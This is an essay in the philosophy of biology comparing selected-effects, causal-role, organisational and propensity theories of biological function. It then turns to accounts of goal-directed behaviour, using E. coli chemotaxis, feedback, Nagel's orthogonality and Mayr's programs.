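An obvious objection is that William Harvey discovered in the seventeenth century that the heart's function is to pump blood, and he knew nothing about natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition is meant to resemble the discovery that water is H₂O, or that the illness people used to call consumption was mostly tuberculosis, rather than to capture what people mean by "function". Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, thinks that concepts are worth analysing, but that the relevant one belongs to present-day biologists, who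 do know about selection. Either reply seems adequate. Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what made it the function, just as people could recognise water before they knew any chemistry.

Millikan also explains the appeal of rival theories, which define function by present features such as feedback or a contribution to survival. She accepts that these features are excellent evidence of function, because as far as anyone knows, nothing has ever had elaborate goal-directed machinery without the right kind of history. But on her view they are not what function consists in, just as turning litmus paper red is excellent evidence of acidity but not what makes something an acid.

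A rival could reply to that comparison that function consists in present organisation, and that selection is merely the usual cause of that organisation. Millikan therefore needs a case in which we can correctly identify a trait's function from its history but not from its present features. She thinks that defective organs provide one.

### A heart that cannot pump

A healthy heart both pumps blood and makes a noise. The two effects have long gone together, but pumping contributed more to survival. An animal whose heart pumped silently would have lived about as long as its neighbours, while one whose heart thumped without moving any blood would have died at once. Selection therefore favoured hearts for pumping, and the noise was a by-product. A doctor with a stethoscope may save a patient's life by listening to the noise, but that does not make the noise a function of the heart, because such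 benefits had no part in producing hearts. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, makes a similar point about the liver. Its capacity to store glycogen and secrete bile helps explain why animals have livers. Livers can also house liver flukes, which helps explain how some animals die but not why animals have livers.

When a heart is too malformed to pump, doctors say that something is wrong with it, which implies that it is still for pumping. The selected-effects account explains this easily, because on that account a heart's function depends on what ancestral hearts did. It is harder to explain if a part's function depends on what it can do now. The philosopher Robert Cummins defended such a view in *Functional Analysis* (1975), where he held that a part must be capable of performing its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view implies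 that a heart with a hole in its dividing wall lacks the function of pumping if it cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life. Cummins accepted this, and did not think that a theory of function had to account for malfunction.

Millikan and Neander both challenge the attempt to explain malfunction without history by comparing a defective heart with typical hearts. Millikan objects that typical instances of a trait do not always succeed. Most mating displays may well fail to attract a mate, but attracting a mate is still what they are for. Neander points out that a disease can affect a whole population, as viruses do in some plants, and the typical organ is then diseased.

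Asking what a part would do under normal conditions doesn't help much either. Millikan imagines that someone throws every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. If normal conditions for a mouse are the ones mice are usually in, then space is now normal, and Amos's main disposition under normal conditions is to explode. She concludes that "normal" has to refer to the conditions in which earlier mice survived with the help of their dispositions.

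This is a good argument against simple statistical accounts, although it does not rule out every definition based on present organisation. The philosopher Paul Davies has also questioned whether history helps. If an organ must have the feature that selection favoured to be a heart, then an organ without that feature is not a heart, and so cannot be a malfunctioning one. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, defends historical accounts by adding a condition about structure to the way biologists sort traits into types. A malformed heart can then count as a heart even though it cannot pump. Some such addition seems necessary, but it is a modest one, because anatomists already recognise an organ by its structure, position and ancestry, often before they know whether it works.

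### Traits that have lost their use

The human appendix raises a different problem for this view. According to Sterelny and Griffiths's textbook, it evolved because it housed bacteria that helped our distant ancestors digest cellulose, which people no longer need to do. If any past selection is enough to give a trait a function, the appendix is still for digesting cellulose, and the eyes of animals that have lived in dark caves for thousands of generations are still for seeing. Biologists usually regard such traits as vestiges, which no longer have their old functions.

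Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith independently proposed that only recent selection should count. Griffiths defined "recent" by how long a useless trait would last. Mutations that damage or reduce a trait keep arising in a population, and if the trait no longer contributes to fitness, selection does not remove them. An evolutionarily significant period for a trait is long enough, given the population's size and mutation rate, to have produced sufficient variants for the trait to shrink noticeably if it were useless. A trait is a vestige relative to an old use if it has not contributed to fitness in that way for such a period. Because the period varies between populations, the same trait can be a vestige in one and still have its function in another.

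In Griffiths's final definition, F is a function of a trait if a recent selective explanation of why some members of the population have the trait must mention F as part of the fitness it gave them. He did not require the trait to have become more common. Darwin thought that some primates first bared their teeth in preparation for an attack, and that this later became a way to show anger. If every member of the population already bared its teeth, the behaviour could gain its new function without spreading at all. Griffiths criticised Neander for requiring the genes for a trait to have increased proportionally. (The definition of hers that Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, quotes requires only that selection favoured them, so it avoids this objection.)

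The restriction to recent selection also allows flight to be a function of feathers, even though early feathers could not have been for flight. Flight is their function now if selection has recently been removing birds whose feathers are bad for flying. Godfrey-Smith (1994) gave other examples. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the organs that some eels use to stun prey may once have only sensed it. A definition based on the first episode of selection would probably give these traits the wrong functions, and biologists rarely know much about that episode anyway. Gould and Vrba's exaptations can acquire functions in this sense if selection maintains them for their new use. If selection has not maintained an exaptation in this way, Millikan (2021) treats it as having only the kind of function that Cummins described, a contribution to some capacity of the whole.

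But a trait can be useful without selection having recently favoured it for that use. Peter Schwartz points out that if every bird in a species has inherited equally good feathers, selection can't favour some birds' feathers over others'. Important traits may be more likely to lack variation in this way, because selection can favour genomes that protect them against the effects of mutation. When Stearns and Kawecki introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies, the traits that mattered more to fitness tended to vary less.

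Even if some birds do inherit feathers that are worse for flying, they may die for a reason unrelated to flight. Schwartz imagines a mutation that makes feathers both less efficient for flying and less warm. If the chicks with this mutation freeze in the nest, selection has preserved the better feathers for their warmth. Real genes can also have unexpected effects. Two groups of researchers disabled a gene called Syk in mice because they expected it to be crucial for certain immune cells. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels also needed the gene. Selection may therefore maintain Syk mainly for its role in the embryo.

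Godfrey-Smith admitted that if traits mostly persist through inertia, many statements about function will be false on his definition. Griffiths's definition is slightly broader, because it also counts selection that would have occurred if mutations had not been unusually rare. This does not help when selection has preserved a trait for a different effect. Schwartz thinks that biologists almost never have enough evidence about recent selection to show that a trait meets either definition, though they are quite sure that feathers are for flying and hearts are for pumping.

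He proposes instead that a trait has function F if selection favoured it for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and it has recently helped its bearers survive or reproduce by doing F. This seems better because the appendix fails the second condition, while feathers meet both even if no badly feathered bird has hatched for a thousand generations. It also requires evidence that biologists are more likely to have, since it is easier to observe that a trait is useful than to show that selection is acting on it. However, it partly concedes the argument to people who deny that history alone determines what a trait is for, since it makes function depend in part on what the trait has been doing lately, whether or not selection was involved.

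### Selection of and selection for

All of these definitions assume that selection can favour a trait for one of its effects rather than another. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) using a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of different sizes. The tube has several levels inside, each with smaller holes than the level above. Balls of the same size are also the same colour, and the smallest are green. If a child turns the tube upright and shakes it, only the green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the balls got through by being small and their colour made no difference.

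The heart is like this. There was selection of noisy hearts and selection for hearts that pump.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, doubted that biologists were entitled to the distinction in his essay *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, which *Fodor's Folly* (2007) reprints with a hostile commentary. Arches that hold up a dome always come with spandrels, and we know the architect wanted the arches because architects have intentions. We can also ask a breeder which trait he is breeding for. But natural selection has no mind, and when two traits always occur together, the same animals survive whichever trait we say selection favoured. Fodor asked whether selection had favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings, and said he had heard of no version of the theory that could answer the question. If there is no answer, there is also no fact about what the bear's coat is for.

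The commentary does not really answer this argument. It objects to the phrase "selected for" because the phrase implies premeditation, but that concedes most of what Fodor wanted to show. It also argues that survival tests every trait in every generation, but it does not explain how a test that two traits pass together could favour only one of them.

Sober's toy is a better answer, because it has no mind either. The balls fell through the holes because of their size, and this would be true even if nobody had ever made a small red ball. One could check by painting a small ball red or making a large green one. "Selection for" is a claim about causes, and two properties can always occur together without both being causes.

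Fodor's own evidence can illustrate this. Over about forty years, experimenters bred silver foxes for tameness, and the foxes also tended to develop floppy ears, short curly tails and piebald coats. Fodor took this to show how many traits can accompany a selected trait without being selected for themselves. But suppose that nobody had been breeding the foxes, and that they had lived beside a village where the tamer ones got more scraps. A tame fox would have eaten well even with upright ears, and a fierce one would have gone hungry even with floppy ears, so tameness would have made the difference without anyone choosing it.

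A trait's biological function can even differ from what a breeder intended. Griffiths describes pigeon breeders who choose birds with long tails because they wrongly believe long tails make pigeons faster. Since the tails do not increase speed, that cannot be their biological function. Their actual effect is to fool the breeders, which is why long-tailed pigeons multiply.

In a 2010 book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, Fodor argued that claims about what would have happened need general laws about which traits succeed, and that no such laws exist because success depends too much on circumstances. Success does depend on circumstances, as do the effects of most causes, but we can know that small size got these balls to the bottom of this toy without knowing a law that covers every toy.

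Being white helped polar bears because it matched the snow, so whiteness and camouflage did not compete. The same coat would not conceal a bear on the grey concrete of a zoo. It seems reasonable to say that selection favoured white coats for the camouflage they gave.

A smaller version of Fodor's problem remains. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its ancestors' ponds were usually flies. Those ancestors fed on flies, but caught them by responding to small, dark, moving things, so both descriptions belong to the correct causal explanation. Millikan and Neander both accept that selection determines functions, but Millikan has said that the frog's visual signal is about frog food, while Neander favoured the small, dark, moving thing. Selection can rule out many candidate functions, such as the heart's noise, but it may not determine which of several descriptions of the same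 success is the right one. This matters little for hearts, but more if one wants to know exactly what an animal is after.

### Whether selection creates or only filters

If selection explains purpose, it must explain why organisms have the traits they do, and Cummins denied that it does. An organism has a heart because it inherited a genetic plan for one. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes his argument that organisms that inherit a mutated plan will have the new structure whether or not it is useful to them. Its usefulness affects only how many such organisms there will be later.

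Sober similarly concluded that selection explains why a population consists of animals with hearts, but not why any particular animal has one. He used the example of a school that admits children to a certain classroom only if they can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any particular child can. Each child can do so because of lessons and practice. On this view, selection is a filter on variation that arises for other reasons.

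Neander replied that this overlooks the effect of repeated selection. An organ such as a heart or an eye takes many genetic changes to evolve, and each round of selection affects the population in which the next change will occur.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a fish population produces a million young in each generation. Mutation A slightly improves the fish's sense of smell, and mutation B improves it much further, but only in fish that already have A. Mutation B occurs in one birth in a million. While only ten of the young in each generation carry A, B will appear in one of them about once in 100,000 generations. If selection spreads A to the whole population, B will appear about once in every generation. Selection has then made the combination about 100,000 times more likely to appear, without any change in the mutation rate.

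Neander seems to be right that selection helps create complex traits, in that they would probably never have appeared without it. This is compatible with blind variation and with Sober's point about individuals. A particular salmon has its sense of smell because of the genes it got from its parents and any new mutations of its own, and the deaths of other fish did not alter those genes. For a trait that arises in a single step, selection may act only as a filter.

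How much this matters depends on what a function has to explain. Griffiths's definition requires an explanation only of why some members of a population have the trait, and Sober agrees that selection can explain that. Millikan's definition is more demanding because each item must exist because of what its predecessors did. A salmon's heart meets this requirement in one way. If the hearts of the salmon's ancestors had not pumped, those ancestors would have died young, and neither the salmon nor its heart would exist. But this explanation involves only the salmon's own ancestors, so it would still be true if no fish had ever had a worse heart and there had been no selection among hearts.

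Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, separates two versions of the account that philosophers had often treated as one. The strong version requires selection for the trait over some alternative. The weak version requires only that the trait helped ancestors survive and reproduce, and so helped cause its own copying. Because the weak version does not require selection, it can assign a purpose to an individual heart without settling the dispute between Neander and Sober, and a trait could have a function even if it never competed with an alternative.

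## The view that function lies in present organisation

Buller's weak version of the selected-effects account doesn't require competition between variants, but it still makes a trait's function depend on the trait's ancestors. Cummins left out the past altogether. He thought that when biologists say the heart's function is to pump blood, they are explaining how animals with hearts circulate their blood. In his view, philosophers had wrongly assumed that such statements explain why a part is present, in this case why animals have hearts.

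He gives the example of a stone in an old mosaic that casts a shadow by which people tell the time. The natural explanation for why the stone is there is that a builder put it there to cast the shadow. But suppose it fell there when the building collapsed, and the local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time is still its function, but this no longer explains why it is there. Hearts are like the fallen stone, because nobody put them in animals on purpose.

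### Taking a system apart

Cummins's method starts from a capacity, something the whole system can do that needs explaining. The biologist breaks this capacity down into simpler capacities of the parts and shows how the parts, as arranged, produce it. An assembly line, for example, can turn out a product that no single worker could make, because each worker does one limited task at the right point. A worker can do many other things, but his function on the line is the task that helps explain its output.

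A mammal's capacity to supply its body with oxygen depends on several parts working together. A muscle in the foot uses oxygen constantly and is too far from the lungs for enough of it to seep across. Blood can carry oxygen because its haemoglobin binds oxygen where it is plentiful and releases it where it is scarce. The heart can pump blood, arteries can withstand the pressure, capillaries have walls thin enough for oxygen to pass through, and many veins have valves that stop blood from flowing backwards. None of these parts could supply the foot alone, but they can do so together because the right side of the heart sends blood to the lungs and the left side sends the returning blood round the body.

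The same analysis applies to the heart. It can pump because its chambers squeeze and relax, its valves open in only one direction, and a patch of cells starts each beat so that the upper chambers contract before the lower ones. The chambers squeeze because muscle cells shorten, and the cells shorten because protein filaments slide past each other. The analysis ends at about this point, because the rest is chemistry that is not specific to hearts.

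Cummins uses the method to define function. The function of a part *x* in a system is to do F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if *x* can do F in the system and the analysis adequately explains how the system does G partly by citing *x*'s capacity to do F. For example, the heart's function is to pump, relative to the analysis of how the circulatory system transports oxygen.

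A part can therefore have different functions relative to different capacities. The function of a black heron's wings is to provide lift when we are explaining how it flies, and shade when we are explaining how it fishes. Gould and Vrba would call the shade only an effect, but on this definition an exaptation has a function if it helps explain something the animal can do. The capacity need not benefit the animal. If pigeons had plenty of food and no predators, flying might only waste their energy, but Cummins thinks we would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly.

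Cummins's account draws no sharp line between functions and other effects, which he admitted "may be philosophically disappointing, but there is no help for it". The difference depends on how worthwhile the analysis is, and that is a matter of degree. In his view, an analysis is more worthwhile if the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity of the whole and different from it in kind, and if the organisation connecting them is complex. He imagines someone explaining the noise of the circulatory system by the noises of its parts, with the heart responsible for the throb. This is true but hardly worth saying, because explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three criteria. Explaining the supply of oxygen by sliding filaments does better, since the two are very different in kind.

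### What anatomists can find out

Few philosophers of biology adopted this idea, but *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994) argued that a whole branch of biology was already using it. Suppose an anatomist wants to know how a fish crushes snails. If one strong muscle pulls two bones together, there is little to analyse. But if the jaw rolls and grinds, and the muscle is far too weak to break a shell, the muscle's function might be to move one bone into a supporting position at a particular moment in the cycle. The anatomist can establish this by experiment. A later discovery that the fish also makes mating sounds with its jaws would not change what the muscle does when the fish eats.

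Some anatomists define function still more broadly. Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert counted everything a structure is able to do, even if it never does it. They thought it might be worth testing a muscle at 40 per cent of its resting length even if the living animal never contracts it by more than 10 per cent. Unused capacities often allow a trait to take on a new role, so anyone interested in exaptation has a reason to measure them.

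Amundson and Lauder's main argument is that anatomists can rarely discover what selection favoured a structure for. They would need evidence that selection acted on the structure and that it did so because of a particular effect. Insect wings are one of the easier cases, because researchers can test models of them. Kingsolver and Koehl's 1985 tests found that very short wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but did help an insect warm up. Perhaps selection first favoured wings for warmth, and then for flight once they were large enough. But wings form a continuous range of sizes, and it is virtually impossible to find out when the change came.

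Someone who counts only recent selection can ignore the origin of wings, but still faces difficulties with living populations. Suppose biologists mark some insects and find that those that cannot stay in the air for long tend not to mate, so average flight time rises over the generations. Wing area, body mass, muscle enzymes and leg length may all change along with flight time, partly because a single gene can affect many traits. The biologists then know that longer flight is a selected effect, but not which trait it is an effect of.

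Nobody can follow a population of fossils in this way. Martin Rudwick, whose paper appears in the anthology by Allen and colleagues, held that palaeontologists test ideas about function much as a mechanical engineer would, by working out what a structure of a given shape could do. They can calculate whether a wing could have kept an animal in the air without knowing how the wing evolved.

This does not refute the selected-effects account, because past selection may determine a trait's function even if biologists can never discover what that selection was. Amundson and Lauder describe their reservations as mainly about what biologists can know. But they do show that anatomists use "function" in a sense that implies nothing about the past, and that much anatomical research would be impossible without it.

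### Disease and malfunction

Functions of this kind need not be good for the organism. A tumour can grow large because nearby blood vessels branch into it. The function of the new vessels, relative to the tumour's capacity to grow, is to supply it with blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can analyse disease and even death this way, and that commentators disagree about whether this is a defect. Cancer researchers would probably not consider it one, since they need to know how tumours work.

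Critics also object that the account assigns functions too freely. Millikan complained that, on Cummins's definition, clouds would have the function of making rain in the water cycle. Amundson and Lauder reply that such an analysis is uninteresting by Cummins's own standards, because the system has too little organisation. That may be true of a raincloud, but it is less convincing for the atmosphere as a whole, which carries heat from the tropics towards the poles through several linked circulations. It would be more consistent to accept that winds can have functions in an analysis of how the atmosphere moves this heat.

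Malfunction is a more serious difficulty, since on this account a heart that cannot pump no longer has the function of pumping. Amundson and Lauder point out that an anatomist can still identify it as a heart, for example from the special junctions between its muscle cells. But the anatomist still cannot say, on this account, that it is failing to perform its function.

Cummins accepts this because he thinks functions explain what a system can do, and a heart that cannot pump does not help explain how blood circulates. He knows that people sometimes use the word for what a designer intended, as when they say that the function of a useless safety device is to prevent accidents. But organisms have no designer whose intentions could set such a standard. On his account, a doctor can still explain why a patient will die unless a surgeon repairs the heart, but she cannot say that the heart is *supposed*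 to pump. The account therefore makes it acceptable to talk of function by removing most of the idea of purpose from it.

### Parts that maintain one another

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to restore purpose to function without appealing to selection. They begin with systems that keep themselves going, such as a candle flame. The flame vaporises wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and removes waste. It therefore maintains the conditions for its own burning, and they call this kind of circle closure. In an organism, closure means that each part helps keep the whole going, and the whole produces and maintains each part.

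A flame has closure, but we do not say that its parts have functions. Mossio and colleagues think this is because they all contribute to a single pattern, the flame itself. They therefore also require the system to be differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that help maintain it in different ways. In a cell, for example, the membrane keeps chemicals at the right concentrations, while DNA provides the template for replacing proteins, which soon break down. On this account, a trait has a function if and only if:

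1. it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system;
2. that organisation produces and maintains the trait; and
3. the system is differentiated.

The heart meets all of these conditions. Its pumping brings nutrients to the cells, removes waste and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity stable. The body in turn grew the heart and keeps it alive, partly with oxygen from the blood that the heart pumps. The body's many other organs help maintain it in different ways. Oxygen from the air fails the second condition because the body does not make it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call it useful rather than functional.

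The organisational account gives a new reading of Wright's idea that hearts are there because they pump. On the selected-effects account, the idea means that today's hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped. It can also be true of a single heart on the organisational account, since that heart still exists this evening because it was pumping this morning.

The circle is also the source of the norms. A self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways to keep existing, and Mossio and colleagues treat these requirements as the standard for its activity. No observer has to choose the standard, whereas on Cummins's account an observer chooses which capacity to analyse. One might doubt that this standard is a norm, since a flame must stay hot to go on burning, but it does not follow that it is supposed to go on burning. The selected-effects account faces a similar doubt, because it is not obvious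 why the success of ancestral hearts means that this heart ought to pump. Both accounts can at least distinguish success from failure without relying on anyone's interests, which may be all that biologists need.

The standard is harder to apply to an individual with a defective organ. For Mossio and colleagues, an organ malfunctions if the body produces and maintains it but it fails to make its contribution. When a person goes blind, they say, the body shifts to a different way of maintaining itself, with new ways of getting about and finding food. But this new organisation does not depend on the eyes, and a person born blind has never had any other. Saying that this person's eyes are malfunctioning requires comparing them with other people's. Mossio and colleagues make the comparison by placing each individual in a class of systems with similar organisation. The standard then depends partly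 on how one draws the class, not only on how this body is organised now.

The account also counts as functions some benefits that many philosophers regard as accidental. Mossio and colleagues allow that holding up glasses may be a secondary function of the nose, and making a noise a secondary function of the heart. In a society with opticians and doctors, these effects can help maintain people, whose bodies in turn maintain their noses and hearts. A trait's primary function is its contribution to the most basic organisation that maintains it, so the primary function of the nose is to warm and moisten air.

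Reproduction is the most awkward case. A salmon's testes do not help keep the salmon alive, and Cummins had already noted that some salmon die as a result of using their sex organs. Mossio and colleagues accept that these organs have no function in the individual's self-maintenance. They suggest that organisms also belong to larger self-maintaining systems that produce new individuals, and that organisms help maintain these systems by reproducing. They admit that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) later extended the account across generations, though critics argue that this makes it historical after all.

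### Looking forward

Other philosophers define function by what a trait is likely to do. For Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, a trait has a function when it gives its bearer a propensity that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat. A propensity is a tendency that may never show itself, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so bees' stings have a function even though most bees never use them. A helpful new trait has a function from the start, so a biologist can say that it later spread because of that function. The heart's noise is a problem for this definition too, because it now helps doctors save lives and so would seem to have a function. Bigelow and Pargetter suggest that the definition should perhaps exclude automatic by-products, which would be present whether or not they helped. But this might also exclude the hollow in which some snails brood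 their eggs, since the winding of the shell produces it anyway. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, defend a related approach that defines functions as contributions to an organism's goals, so they must also explain what a goal is.

### Two questions about a trait

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell objects in *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) that the propensity view does not address the problem that historical accounts were meant to solve. Allen and colleagues describe her example of two butterflies. The Monarch's colours warn birds that it is poisonous. The Viceroy has similar colours and, in the traditional story, is harmless but benefits because birds mistake it for a Monarch. The colours now give both butterflies much the same protection, but the two species have them for different reasons. Mitchell concludes that biologists use the language of function for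 more than one explanatory task.

Pluralists about function respond to the dispute by accepting both notions. They hold that biologists need a function that selection favoured when they ask why a trait is there, and a function of Cummins's kind when they ask how a system works. Millikan regards both notions as useful in biology and says that Cummins's aim was entirely different from her own. Allen and Bekoff left the two notions in tension in a 1992 paper, but in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior* (1995) they say that both have a role.

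The salmon shows why this view is attractive. Biologists can explain how it gets home by describing what its sense of smell, its memory of the stream and its swimming muscles each contribute. The Lake Michigan experiment provided evidence for part of that explanation, but it did not show why salmon have such a memory. Answering that question would require knowing whether earlier salmon left more offspring because they remembered their streams.

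The two kinds of explanation are still connected. Cummins pointed out that biologists can say how a part helps an organism survive only once they know what it does. For instance, a small sac in some freshwater protozoa keeps them from bursting by expelling excess water. Griffiths's definition relies on the same connection, since it identifies a trait's selected function by what the trait contributed to fitness.

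Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, doubts that this division is so neat. She argues that physiologists also rely on a notion of normal function when they explain how bodies operate, and that selected functions can supply it even though they do not cause anything in the body today. A textbook describes how a heart works when nothing is wrong with it, so its author needs a standard for setting aside hearts that cannot pump. Neander is right that Cummins's original definition does not provide one. But pluralists could take the standard from the organisational account, if its defenders can say which individuals belong in the same class without relying on ancestry.

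## What makes behaviour goal-directed

An account of what traits are for does not explain what makes behaviour goal-directed, as a salmon's journey upriver seems to be. Biologists and philosophers have mostly attributed goal-directedness to one of four things: feedback that corrects errors, a program the organism inherits, a larger structure around the organism that steers it, or something inside the organism that represents the goal. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, quote a recent survey that found "no consensus" on what "goal-directed" means in biology. A bacterium is a good test of all four ideas because biologists know its machinery well enough to follow each step.

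### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards certain nutrients although it cannot steer. It has several flagella, which are long filaments that rotate like propellers. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a smooth run. Clockwise rotation makes the bundle separate, and the cell tumbles before setting off in a new direction. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

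The cell delays its next tumble if conditions are improving, but it cannot choose a better direction when it tumbles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of its runs lead up the gradient and last 1.5 seconds, while the other half lead down and last 1 second. In 100 runs the cell swims up for 75 seconds and down for 50, so it makes progress up the gradient even though every new direction is random.

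Some cells find a gradient by comparing the concentrations at their front and back. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, Berg and others established that *E. coli* instead compares the present concentration with that of the recent past. This requires a memory of a few seconds, which the cell keeps in its receptors.

The receptors sit in the cell's membrane and control an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it supplies phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. When an attractant binds to the receptors, it inhibits CheA, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell goes longer without tumbling. The system can respond to a change of about one part in a thousand in how many receptors are occupied.

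Without a further mechanism, a cell in a uniformly rich broth would hardly ever tumble. Two more enzymes prevent this by adding and removing methyl groups, small chemical tags that make a receptor more active. Each receptor has four or five places for them. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains that one enzyme, CheR, mainly tags inactive receptors, while the other, CheB, mainly removes tags from active ones. When an attractant makes the receptors less active, CheR therefore adds tags until their activity returns to its usual intermediate level. The number of tags changes with a delay, so it reflects the concentration the cell met a little earlier.

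A simplified equation shows why the activity returns to the same level. Let *a* be the receptors' activity, *m* their average number of tags, and *a*₀ the activity at which the two enzymes cancel out. Then

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*),

where *k* sets the speed. The number of tags stops changing only when *a* = *a*₀, whatever the concentration outside. Engineers call this integral feedback, because *m* adds up past errors, and *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* credits Yi and colleagues with showing that the bacterium's adaptation depends on it. While the cell is swimming up a gradient, the concentration keeps rising and *m* lags behind. The activity therefore stays below *a*₀, and tumbles remain rare.

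### Steering by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed that behaviour is teleological when negative feedback controls it. In negative feedback, a system's remaining distance from a goal affects what it does next, so that it cuts back any movement that would overshoot. Their example of a machine with a purpose of its own was a torpedo that seeks its target. A clock does not qualify because its movement does not tend towards any final condition, even though somebody designed it for a purpose.

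Feedback explains how a goal can affect behaviour without acting backwards in time. The torpedo responds to its current error, not to its future arrival. Feedback can also fail. A machine that overcorrects will swing further each time and miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

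Not all purposeful behaviour involves correction along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the strike purposeful but reserved "teleological" for behaviour that feedback guides as it happens.

The bacterium has two feedback loops, and only one of them guides it to food. In the first, CheR and CheB correct errors in the activity of the receptors, and they do this just as well in a uniform broth, where the cell swims in no particular direction. In the second, swimming changes the concentration around the cell, which changes how soon it tumbles. This loop brings the cell to food, but the cell registers only whether the last few seconds brought an improvement, not how far away the food is. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined the error as the difference between the present state and the final one, and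 nothing in the bacterium registers that difference. Their definition covers the bacterium only if a rough indication of the error is enough.

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and then the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, looked for a property more general than feedback that people, animals and machines could all share. Nagel relied on two features. Behaviour has *plasticity* if the system can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes. It has *persistence* if the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. For instance, the water content of mammalian blood stays near 90 per cent. If it rises or falls much, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

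The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who accepted this general approach could use feedback to explain why an organism's behaviour tends towards an end, and natural selection to explain why organisms with such feedback exist. If this is right, selection needs no goal of its own to produce things that have goals.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl also has plasticity, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and persistence, because it rolls back if someone nudges it. Nagel admitted that if the marble counted as goal-directed, so would nearly everything that settles into equilibrium, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

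He therefore followed Sommerhoff and added a condition called orthogonality. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The laws of physics would allow the kidneys to work at any speed whatever the state of the blood, and only the body's construction links the two. In the bowl, the marble's position determines how strongly gravity pulls it back towards the bottom, so these variables are not independent.

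In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers six versions of this idea and rejects them all. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band is goal-directed, because temperature alters its length while gravity pulls on the weight. If the system needs two independent forces to restore it, a pendulum with a steel weight and a magnet underneath still qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes that pendulum, but also excludes the regulation of blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

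The final version of Nagel's account requires the system itself to create the balance between disturbance and correction. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. Once someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed, whatever the spread of the arms. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl, because if someone smashes the bowl, nothing brings the marble back to the middle.

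"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) offers a simpler way to exclude the marble, though it does not discuss this case. It counts behaviour as purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy for it, which a marble does not. But this condition excludes too much. The paper classes a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy comes from the air, yet a soaring vulture may well be on its way to a carcass.

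Bedau's own explanation is that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. He imagines an animal whose sense of balance depends on a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity. The body moves just as the marble did, but Bedau thinks it is part of a goal-directed system because its movement benefits the animal. He is probably right that adding more springs and magnets to a pendulum will never give it a goal, but it is less clear that adding a benefit will. A moth gains nothing by circling a lamp, and a salmon that people have moved to an unsuitable river may gain nothing by returning there, yet both seem goal-directed. Bedau could answer that such behaviour is usually beneficial. That brings his account of goals close to an account of function, and the plankton that follow light but benefit by avoiding predators suggest that a behaviour's goal can differ from its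 function.

### A program that encodes the end

Mayr thought that the essential thing in goal-directed behaviour was a program that had evolved by natural selection and that encoded the end point. In his view, the program starts the behaviour and determines where it stops, while feedback makes it more accurate. A program is closed if all its instructions are in the genes, and open if what the animal learns can modify it. A salmon would have an open program, because the smell of its home stream is learned and added late.

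On Mayr's view, the marble's behaviour isn't goal-directed, because the marble has no program. Mayr called processes that reach an end simply through the laws of nature, such as a rock falling down a well, "teleomatic". His view can also account for a salmon heading for a stream that dried up while the fish was at sea. The stream can't send the salmon any signals, so feedback from the goal can't be what makes the journey goal-directed. On Mayr's view, the journey is goal-directed because the program guiding it was in the fish before it set out.

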